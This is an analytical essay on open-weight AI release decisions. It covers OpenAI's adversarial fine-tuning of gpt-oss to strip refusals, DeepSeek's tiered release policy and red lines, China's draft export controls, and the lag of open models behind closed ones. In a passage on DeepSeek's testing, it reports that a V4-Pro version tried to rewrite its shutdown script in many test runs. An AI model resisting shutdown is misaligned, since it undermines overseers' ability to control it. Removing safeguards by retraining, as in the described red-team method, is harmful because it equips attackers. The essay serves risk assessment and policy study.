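Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in March 2025 that the company would release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. He then postponed the release twice. In June he said the research team had done something unexpected and needed more time, a reason unrelated to safety. On 11 July, about a week before the planned release, he said OpenAI had to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas because it couldn't take the weights back once they were released. OpenAI published the models on 5 August, roughly three weeks late.

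Moonshot released Kimi K2 on the same day as Altman's second announcement, and OpenAI may have delayed partly to improve its own model after seeing a strong rival. There is no evidence that it used the time this way, though, and the tests it later described were serious.

OpenAI tested what a determined attacker could do with the weights. Its researchers retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing harmful requests and to get better at harmful tasks. They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web search, and another on hacking puzzles like those in security competitions. They compared these versions with other developers' open models and with o3, OpenAI's leading closed reasoning model at the time.

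The retrained versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of "High", the level in its internal rules at which a model could significantly help someone cause severe harm. So a version of gpt-oss that an attacker had improved would fall short too.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that on the test of practical biology knowledge where gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed model, the best models were within five points of the score OpenAI estimated for human experts. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI nonetheless concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add to the biological capabilities available to the public, but it judged the addition small and went ahead.

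So OpenAI had two arguments for publishing: that the model stayed below a fixed level of danger, and that similar models were already public. The second would have been weak on its own, because it would justify matching any rival's model, however dangerous.

OpenAI's finding also becomes less reliable over time. Its researchers knew more about training than most attackers would, so their estimate was probably cautious for August 2025. But the weights remain available while attackers' methods improve. Someone retraining gpt-oss today could use better techniques, training data and software for running agents. This matters less in practice because an attacker today would start from one of the much stronger open models published since.

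### A release that suited both motives

The tests are decent evidence that OpenAI cared about the danger. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI had defined the "High" level before it knew the result. If a retrained gpt-oss had reached that level, OpenAI would have found it hard to publish the weights without breaking its own rules, because anyone who downloads them can remove any safeguards OpenAI adds.

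The outcome also suited OpenAI commercially. The larger gpt-oss performed about as well as o4-mini, a cheaper model that OpenAI sold alongside o3. On 7 August, two days after publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a closed model. It treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" in biology and chemistry and added safeguards to the hosted service. OpenAI could also charge more for GPT-5, the model it considered more dangerous. A company might therefore have opened gpt-oss and kept GPT-5 closed whether it cared only about profit or mainly about misuse.

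A delay is better evidence of a company's motives when the company gives up more by waiting. OpenAI gave up little by waiting three weeks, because it was planning to release the model for free. 观察者网 reports that Anthropic decided to postpone training its next model from November 2026 to January. That is stronger evidence of a safety motive, since it holds back a product the company intends to sell, but it isn't evidence about open weights, which Anthropic doesn't offer for its flagships.

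### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

DeepSeek published its conditions on the evening of 3 December 2026, in a 12-page Chinese summary of its internal policy on severe risks. After the document disappeared from the company's website, 观察者网 worked from a copy that users had saved. 观察者网 gave no reason for the removal, so DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy itself or only that version of the text.

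The summary opened with a commitment to keep releasing open weights. DeepSeek argued that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model and let users keep their data on their own machines. It also argued that defenders benefit from models they can adapt and run themselves. For each new model, DeepSeek would decide whether to offer it as a service, as a download or both.

DeepSeek would decide separately whether to offer a model on its website and API and whether to publish its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

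The assessment would cover four areas:

- cyberattacks, especially large ones
- chemical and biological risks, meaning help with designing, making, obtaining or using such weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving large numbers of people or swaying important decision-makers
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model

Almost all AI companies' published safety policies set limits for weapons and cyberattacks, but fewer cover manipulation. DeepSeek's list closely matches the four risks in the EU's 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, so the company may have written it partly with European regulators in mind.

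In each area DeepSeek would ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 distinguishes, for example, between a model that could deceive people but shows no tendency to do so and one that does it readily.

Before publishing weights, DeepSeek would repeat the tests without the filters that protect its hosted service. Tests with the filters on can understate how often the bare model behaves unsafely, as an evaluation by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, shows. According to 智东西, DeepSeek commissioned Concordia to assess a version of V4-Pro, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down 40 per cent of the time without the filters and 12 per cent of the time with them.

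This is still an easier test than the one OpenAI set for gpt-oss. Removing the service's filters shows how the model behaves as published, but OpenAI also retrained its model to find out how much more dangerous an attacker could make it. The accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't mention retraining. Unless DeepSeek also retrains its models, one could pass the test as published and become dangerous after someone else spends a few days retraining it.

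### L1, L2 and L3

In each area, DeepSeek would then place the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the best existing models that anyone can download and the best closed ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that a model's overall ranking doesn't decide its tier.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
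|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Routine safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis showing a safety margin that DeepSeek has recorded internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

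A model could be L1 for manipulation and L3 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek would then restrict the weights, since reaching the closed frontier in any one area is enough. This rule would restrict a specialised model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at something dangerous. It would also let DeepSeek publish a very good general model if its abilities in all four areas were behind the closed frontier.

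In the red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses whether the model could contribute to an unacceptable outcome. It took its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has five across the four areas. Each red line accounts for where people would use the model, who might cause harm with it, and what the model would enable them to do. The safety margin for L3 is the distance between the nearest red line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek adds its safeguards.

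According to 智东西, L2 would also require DeepSeek to favour safeguards that still work after publication. Removing dangerous material from the training data would qualify better than a filter on the website, which downloaders never receive. DeepSeek would also have to consider releasing the model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. In its general risk assessment, which is not limited to L2, it would record how likely and severe each harm is, how uncertain those estimates are, and the model's marginal and cumulative contribution to the risk.

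The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also promised to keep the people who test a model organisationally separate from those who manage its release. That would help, but both groups answer to the same company, and the committee includes people from the teams whose work it judges.

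If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek could pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). Moonshot took roughly the last approach before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### A bar that other companies move

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other models can do, so a model can move to a different tier even if it stays the same. On Moonshot's hacking test, for example, Kimi K3 scored 33.3 per cent, K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which has been open since 10 September, scored 85.7 per cent.

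Suppose these were the only open models and this test alone decided the tier for cyberattacks. In August, a new model scoring 81 per cent would have been far above K3, and DeepSeek's committee would have had to approve it. From 10 September the same model, just as good at attacking software, would have been in L1, below V4.1-Flash, and DeepSeek could have released it after routine checks.

In this example, DeepSeek itself raised the L1 limit. If its own published models count towards the comparison, each strong release makes it easier to publish the next model, unless that one is stronger again. Any other company can also raise the limit by publishing a strong model, even if it did no safety tests. The limit therefore depends on the least cautious company able to publish a leading open model. It also never comes down, because nobody can recall published weights.

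The marginal-risk reasoning in Meta's framework is a good argument for adjusting the limit as other models are released. A fixed limit can leave a cautious company withholding a model long after equivalent ones are widely available.

But a model can add risk even if it scores no higher than what is already available. V4.1-Flash is about a fifth the size of K3.1 Pro, so many more people can afford to run it. If DeepSeek next published a 30-billion-parameter model that was slightly worse than both at attacking software, it would belong in L1, even though people could run it on an ordinary computer and get almost the same skill. The tier alone would miss this added risk, but DeepSeek's written assessment could catch it because it is supposed to cover what a release adds.

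The upper limit also moves, because a DeepSeek model in L3 can fall into L2 when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a better closed model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by six months to a year. If closed models keep improving at about that pace, L3 would usually delay a release by some months rather than ban it permanently. DeepSeek could hold a model back until others overtake it, then apply the L2 conditions.

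The red lines are the part of the policy meant to stay fixed. A model that falls from L3 to L2 still needs a red-line analysis, and DeepSeek could still refuse to publish it. But L1 models don't need the analysis, so if another company had already published a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek could release any weaker model without one.

The tiers also work poorly when open and closed models are nearly equal. L2 covers the gap between them, so fewer models fall into it as the gap narrows. If the best open model overtook the closed frontier in some area, a new model could be weaker than the best open model but still ahead of the closed frontier. By the reported definitions, it would then belong in both L1, which requires routine checks, and L3, which sets the strictest conditions. This is plausible, given how close K3.1 Pro came to the closed models on some tests.

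Under DeepSeek's tiers, gpt-oss would have been in L2, just under the L3 line, because OpenAI found that it might slightly exceed the best open models in biology but was below o3. DeepSeek's rules would have called for a red-line analysis and committee approval, which is fairly similar to what OpenAI did.

### Where danger and income coincide

L3 applies to the models that are worth the most to sell. R in the earlier rule is high for these models, so a company has a commercial reason to keep them closed even if they would be safe to publish. DeepSeek could withhold the weights, cite L3 and sell access through its API. Outsiders would see the same thing whether the model was dangerous or DeepSeek was using safety as an excuse.

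The expected delay also fits a commercial plan. xAI and Meta sold Grok 2.5 and Muse Spark 1.2, respectively, while they were new and published them once something better existed. A company following DeepSeek's policy in good faith could release its models on the same timetable.

This makes V4.1-Pro less useful as a test of how investors have affected DeepSeek. V4.1-Flash already had the highest hacking score of the open models Moonshot tested, so a stronger V4.1-Pro would probably be at least L2 for cyberattacks, unless DeepSeek had removed some of that skill. Before December, withholding its weights would have looked like a commercial decision, but now DeepSeek could cite rules it wrote before the release.

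If DeepSeek withheld a model's weights for safety, it could make that reason easier to believe by naming the area that caused the problem and letting an outside evaluator confirm the result. Since it judges each area separately, it could also try to remove the dangerous skill and release the resulting model. If it did neither and still sold access to the full model to anyone who paid, protecting its income would be the more likely reason.

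Removing the skill from a model wouldn't necessarily lead its developer to release the weights. Alibaba removed data on attacks from Qwen4-Max's training set but still withheld the weights.

Commercial pressure can also favour publication. DeepSeek's reputation rests on open weights, and several of its new shareholders would benefit from a free model. A committee that includes product managers might be tempted to choose a generous comparison and call a borderline model L1. 观察者网 asks what the company would choose if safety and commercial interests conflicted, and 刘 doubts that companies will always keep self-imposed promises.

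### Has the policy stopped anything?

As of 5 December 2026, when the policy was two days old, there were no reports that DeepSeek had used it to block a release. DeepSeek had published all its earlier flagships before announcing the policy. OpenAI released gpt-oss after testing it, and Mistral released Large 4 despite signs that it could help attackers. Meta has not named any model that it withheld under its framework.

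But a company has little to gain by announcing that it has built something dangerous, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems.

Safety concerns can stop a company from offering a model widely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic kept from the general public in spring 2026 because of the model's cyber abilities. But Anthropic had no plan to publish the weights, so it gave up sales rather than an open release.

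So far, safety concerns have more often changed what developers publish than whether they publish it. Moonshot removed attack material from K3.1 Pro and released the model on schedule. 观察者网 reports that Tencent, like Alibaba, has said it will reduce its advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks because of the risks of open weights. OpenAI had filtered some dangerous material out of the training data for gpt-oss. This compromise is attractive to a company that wants to keep publishing, since most customers don't need a model that can break into other people's computers. But it only works if developers can remove that skill without losing useful ones, and finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to attack.

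### Who decides what is safe enough?

DeepSeek would decide for itself which tier a model belongs in and whether its safety margin is large enough. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek would rely on expert judgement and has set no fixed numerical limits. The company also would not have to publish the full analysis behind a decision to open an L3 model.

Leaving out numerical thresholds has some advantages. Tests go out of date quickly, so a score that meant danger in 2025 might mean little on a harder test a year later. A company that knows the threshold can also train a model to stay just below it. But without any numbers, outsiders can't check whether DeepSeek applied the same standard to two models, and the committee could approve a model in January that it would have rejected in June.

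Secrecy also has a reasonable defence, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological attack could itself help an attacker. DeepSeek could still show the analysis to a trusted evaluator. It has promised to summarise the test results in each model's public documentation, including any from outside the company, and to explain the decision to release. Readers would get the conclusion and some of the evidence, but not enough to recalculate the margin.

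The Concordia evaluation is a point in DeepSeek's favour, because DeepSeek paid for it and the result was unflattering. But Concordia also helped write the framework DeepSeek uses for its red lines, so it would be better to have a second evaluator that worked on neither the evaluation nor the framework.

A harder problem is that nobody knows how to demonstrate the margin that L3 demands. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous, but "cannot show that it is safe". If testers find no dangerous ability, they may just not have looked in the right way. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that Anthropic admitted the same month that, after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6, it couldn't confidently rule out that the model might help a moderately resourced state develop weapons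 of mass destruction.

Open models have since caught up with systems of that generation, so open developers now face this problem too. The published wording of DeepSeek's policy allows its committee either to insist on strong proof of a margin or to accept the absence of alarming results as proof. Under the stricter reading, the committee might never approve an L3 model, and the policy would amount to a ban on opening models at the closed frontier, while under the looser one it could approve almost any of them.

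*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes that British and American government bodies have recognised restricting open releases of frontier models as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that no clear procedure exists for deciding when to do so.

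## China's draft export controls on large models

A government can also stop open releases, whatever a company or its safety committee would prefer. China's government matters most because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls that would cover the largest of these models, although under the draft, publishing the weights would be one of the easier ways to send a model abroad.

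### The ministry meetings of mid-2026

Officials had been discussing limits with the companies since about June. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from 8 July, reported that the Ministry of Commerce had led several meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Two of the story's unnamed sources said the discussions covered both closed and open models. Officials also raised the idea of making it a national security offence to steal or leak AI technology, and of restricting who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups.

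The sources said any limits might apply only to future models, and Reuters couldn't establish whether or when they would take effect. A group of Chinese legal experts had discussed a stricter system in May. Under their proposal, developers of basic open-source tools would only have to notify the authorities, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the government would ban public release of the most sensitive frontier models or keep them inside China.

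The meetings didn't stop Moonshot and Alibaba from publishing the weights of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max that summer.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48. Only one of its two parts is a draft.

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, which lists technologies that companies may not export and those they may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ministries proposed to ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, and they accepted public comments until 15 November.

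The other part took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register certain transfers of these technologies in advance, and this requirement lasts until the final rules replace it, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

### Which models the draft would restrict

荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, sets out the tests. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if it met any one of these conditions:

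- at least 10^26 floating-point operations of computation (a 1 followed by 26 zeros)
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- ability at a "globally leading level", meaning a place in the top ten

荣 doesn't say whose ranking would count. The first condition presumably refers to training, as similar thresholds elsewhere do.

The size test is easier to meet than the computation test for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training data. Qwen4-Max has 71 billion active parameters, so Alibaba would have had to train it on about 235 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. Later stages of training add to the total, but Qwen4-Max may well fall short of the computation test. It meets the size test, with 2.4 trillion total parameters.

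A developer could stay under the size limit and still meet the ranking test. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but 荣 puts it in the world's top ten. As with DeepSeek's own tiers, a model could stop meeting this test simply because rivals released better ones.

The draft also has tests for training data and for AI agents. It would restrict models trained on data that the Chinese state classes as "important", and prohibit the export of those trained on "core" data, a more sensitive category. For agents, one of several sufficient conditions is supporting at least 200 outside tools and picking the right one 90 per cent of the time. 荣 expects this to affect mainly the agent software of companies such as Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot. But small models are getting good at using tools too, and the boundary between the software and the model isn't obvious.

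Two further entries in the draft cover hacking. One would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and the other would restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. A general model can do some of both. If officials decided that a strong enough general model counted as malicious-code technology, its developer couldn't export it, however small it was.

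### How the draft treats open release

A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson explained on the day of the announcement, in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), that the exemptions depend on whether restricted technology leaves China. A foreign customer who uses a model through an API, a website or an app receives only its answers, so the draft doesn't cover these services.

Publishing the weights moves the technology abroad, so it would need a licence. But the licence would be automatic, and the spokesperson said that in most cases companies could export as soon as they had filed. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt.

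If a Chinese company had a new model with 2.4 trillion parameters, trained on ordinary data, the draft controls would apply differently depending on how the company supplied the model to foreign customers.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through its API | Not covered |
| Publishes the weights | Covered, with an automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Covered, but an automatic licence may be available |
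| Installs a private copy on a foreign bank's servers | Covered, and needs an ordinary licence |

If the company sold API access for ten days and then published the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, it would need no licence for the first ten days, then an automatic licence to publish them. Once the weights were public, the bank could download them, and the exemption for public technology would apply.

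The draft would most hinder foreign sales of private copies, the kind of sale that much of Mistral's business is built on. A Chinese company that wanted foreign banks to run its largest model on their own machines would find it simpler to publish the weights than to license them privately. This gives companies a small incentive to release models openly, though they can avoid the paperwork entirely by selling only API access.

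The exemption also seems to cover models whose licences require large hosts to pay. 荣 treats the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as exempt, although neither licence meets the usual definition of open source. ERNIE 5.0, a closed Baidu model with more than 2 trillion parameters, is not exempt, but Baidu could still sell access to it abroad.

DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the required registration by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). The news came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which had reason to make the process look easy. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) adds that MiniMax registered some models it hasn't released yet, for both open release and overseas licensing. One start-up founder told 财联社 that smaller companies used to have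 to guess what the rules allowed, so they were often cautious abroad.

### Did the draft keep Qwen4-Max closed?

Alibaba may have withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max because of the draft controls. It launched the model on Monday, 16 November, the day after the comment period ended. The model exceeds the proposed size limit, and Alibaba had attended the ministry's meetings that summer.

But nothing changed legally on 15 November, which was only the last day for comments on the draft catalogue. The registration duty was already a month old, and under the draft Alibaba could have got an automatic licence to publish the weights.

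The best evidence against a link is Moonshot's release of the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 5 November, during the comment period and under the same registration duty. At 2.8 trillion parameters, the model is larger than Qwen4-Max. Z.ai, which had also attended the meetings, had made GLM-5.3 available to download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

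Alibaba might have been waiting for the final rules, since it couldn't take back published weights if the rules turned out stricter. But the exemption for public technology gives a company worried about stricter rules a reason to publish early. Its weights would already be public when the final catalogue took effect, whereas if it waited, the automatic licence might be gone. Publishing early could also annoy officials, and Alibaba has a much larger business in China to protect than Moonshot does.

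Officials could also have privately asked Alibaba to keep the model closed, and the draft would not show it. Webster notes that the government can stop a release by legal or other means (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). But officials would have needed a reason to stop Alibaba and not Moonshot. The data rules could be that reason if Alibaba had trained on sensitive Chinese data, but there is no evidence that it did.

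Neither Stan nor Bloomberg attributed the closure to the draft export rules, and no other reports seem to link the two. Alibaba also normally kept its Max models closed long before the rules were drafted. The rules may have been one more small reason for caution, but Alibaba's commercial interests explain the decision better.

Later events could change that assessment. If Alibaba published Qwen4-Max's weights soon after a final catalogue confirmed the automatic licence, that would suggest it had been waiting for the rules. If it published them only after launching a successor, the decision to withhold them until then would look commercial.

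### Support for openness, insistence on control

On 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks this is weaker evidence that China will keep its models open than some listeners assumed. Xi's next point was about risk, security and keeping AI controllable, and the phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan that predates large language models. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and, as of August, hadn't decided how to balance them.

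China has practical reasons to support openness. Open models bring Chinese technology into foreign companies' products and may send business to Chinese cloud providers. They also put pressure on the high prices of American closed models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that China can't match American computing power, so it gains from letting developers around the world improve its models for free. If the government closed these models, China would lose these benefits and American companies would no longer face some of their cheapest competitors.

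The argument for control is that some exports can't be reversed. 荣 traces the draft largely to Manus, an AI agent company that developed its technology in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta that December. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026. If that case was the main inspiration, the ministries were thinking mostly about companies and private technology leaving the country, which would explain why they were so lenient towards published weights.

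The ministry called the revision routine, and Yuyuan Tantian said AI companies could carry on with their commercial plans "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The ChinaTechNews article *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) concludes that Beijing wants to keep control over how its technology goes abroad, not to prevent it from going. That fits the draft well, but the government would also need a licensing system if it later decided to prevent some releases.

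Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would be enough to make China do so, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the best models need hardware costing up to millions of dollars. A threat to China's own computer systems seems a more likely reason. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher quoted by Shen (2026), expects that China may find open models too dangerous to release once they approach the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

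In August Webster cited a British and American government assessment that Chinese models lagged significantly in offensive hacking. That assessment is less reassuring now, because K3.1 Pro did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test. The Chinese government already had a registration system when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, and it evidently let the release go ahead. It seems that either Beijing's limit on hacking skill is higher than K3.1 Pro's level, or officials hadn't yet worked out how to apply a limit.

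### Where the rule stands

On 29 October the catalogue was still a draft and the registration duty was in force, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The comment period has since closed, so the ministries could issue a final version at any time. It is unclear whether they had done so by 5 December, so anyone relying on the thresholds should check whether they have changed.

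The draft classifies the weights of the largest Chinese models as restricted technology, but an automatic licence would let companies publish them easily. If the ministries removed that licence, or limited it to models below some level of hacking ability, they could stop Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai from opening their next flagships all at once. DeepSeek's 105 billion yuan and Liang's control of the company would not exempt it. The earlier argument that one company will always publish its best model even if the others stop would then fail, because it assumes that each company is free to choose.

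Such a change would not take down Kimi K3.1 Pro or any other model already online, and it would not apply to Meta, Google or Mistral. Chinese companies could still sell access to their newest models abroad through their APIs. Those with enough processors to serve foreign customers might earn more than before, because the rule would stop all their Chinese rivals from giving away a substitute.

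## What would still reach the public if flagships stayed closed

Suppose every developer, for commercial reasons, sold its best model only as a service but kept publishing smaller ones. The public would wait longer to download each new capability but would still get it, because small models keep improving.

A company that closes its flagship models only to protect sales holds back its newest models, whether or not they are dangerous. But a model that can help a novice break into a hospital's network is just as harmful when it is the tenth best in the world as when it was the best. Unless hospitals improve their defences, small models will eventually be able to give the same help, and the company will have no reason to keep them closed.

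A given level of AI skill also gets cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 in a year and $10 to $40 in two.

### How far the best open models trail

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better.

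This test is generous to open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap of 8 points implies a similar lag of about seven months, since Epoch found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year.

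Even six months may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions aren't published. Epoch also notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed companies also don't always release their best models, and benchmark comparisons leave out models that outsiders can't test.

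One example comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores.

| Programming test | GLM-5.2 (open) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 5.7 |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 36.3 |

In PortBench, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. It is also a harder test, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

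Some of the shortest estimates measure the lag only on the day an open model comes out. For example, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier on Artificial Analysis's index. Epoch's daily average also includes the time users spent waiting for the next open release while closed models kept improving.

Hacking skills seem to spread at about the same speed. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published test results in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open models had trailed by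 six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

By the summer, the newest closed models had pulled far ahead of open ones. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Testers still judged K3 capable of attacking small, poorly defended companies on its own once someone had given it access to their networks.

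### Models that run on one graphics card

GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 were all flagships, or close to it, when they came out. If developers stopped releasing such models openly, the lags above would no longer apply. The lag for small models would be a better guide. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that run on a single graphics card costing less than $2,500 trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months.

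Epoch first estimated the largest model that would fit on a consumer graphics card, assuming that users compress the weights to about half a byte per parameter and leave room for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. The limit was about 28 billion parameters on Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the newer RTX 5090. Epoch then drew one trend line through the best small open models and another through the best models of any kind, and measured the average distance between them.

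| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 |
| Arena (votes on anonymous answers) | 12.4 |

The lag was longest on Arena, the only one of the four that doesn't use fixed questions with known answers. Tuning small models to benchmarks would produce this pattern, and Epoch warns that the real-world lag may be somewhat longer than its figures. Long tasks also need more memory than Epoch allowed for, but people can run somewhat larger models if they accept slower or worse answers. The estimate is more than a year old, and Epoch doesn't appear to have updated it.

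### Qwen3.8-27B against Claude Opus 4.6

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B is an example of a lag of about six months. Alibaba released the weights on 13 August 2026, and under Epoch's assumptions the compressed 27-billion-parameter model just fits on an RTX 4090. Qwen's model card compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic launched as its closed flagship on 5 February.

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
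|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 84.3 | 72.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competitive programming) | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 30.8 | 40.0 |

The card gives scores for both models on nine text tests and ten tests that involve images or screens. The small model did better on five of the text tests and all ten of the others.

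But Alibaba chose the tests, and two of the five text wins came on benchmarks it had built. Some of the 8-point lead on SWE-bench Pro may also come from corrections to the test. Alibaba fixed faulty tasks and reran the other models on the corrected version, but for Opus 4.6 it used Anthropic's published score.

Opus 4.6's largest lead over Qwen3.8-27B was on Humanity's Last Exam, which depends heavily on knowledge. A small model has less room to store facts, so it may catch up sooner on skills such as operating a computer than on specialist biology. None of the tests on the model card measures help with weapons or cyberattacks, so the card can't show that Qwen3.8-27B is as dangerous as Opus 4.6.

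### When today's frontier would be downloadable

Suppose a closed model first reaches some capability on 5 December 2026. If past lags hold, the public could download an equally capable model on these dates.

| Lag | Months | Downloadable |
|---|---|---|
| Best open model, Epoch's generous test | 4 | April 2027 |
| Best open model, Epoch's stricter test | 6 | June 2027 |
| Best open model, hacking | 6–7 | June to July 2027 |
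| Best open model, private benchmarks | 8–10 | August to October 2027 |
| Small model on one graphics card | 6–12 | June to December 2027 |

If flagships stayed closed, only the last row would still describe what people could download. The halt would add two to eight months to Epoch's four-month figure, though the comparison is rough because Epoch used different methods for the two estimates. Developers might also keep releasing medium-sized models openly, as Alibaba did with its 125-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August, and those would probably arrive sooner than the small ones.

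The wait could be longer. Open models were about four months further behind on private tests than on public ones. If the same were true of small models, they would lag by 10 to 16 months, and people could first download a model with this capability between October 2027 and April 2028. A developer can also let its small models fall behind, as Google has with Gemma, whose largest model has had no successor since April.

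### Copying from closed models

Small models catch up partly by distillation. In Epoch's data, Qwen2.5 32B scored 26 on Artificial Analysis's index when it came out in September 2024. A version that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model scored 41 the following January.

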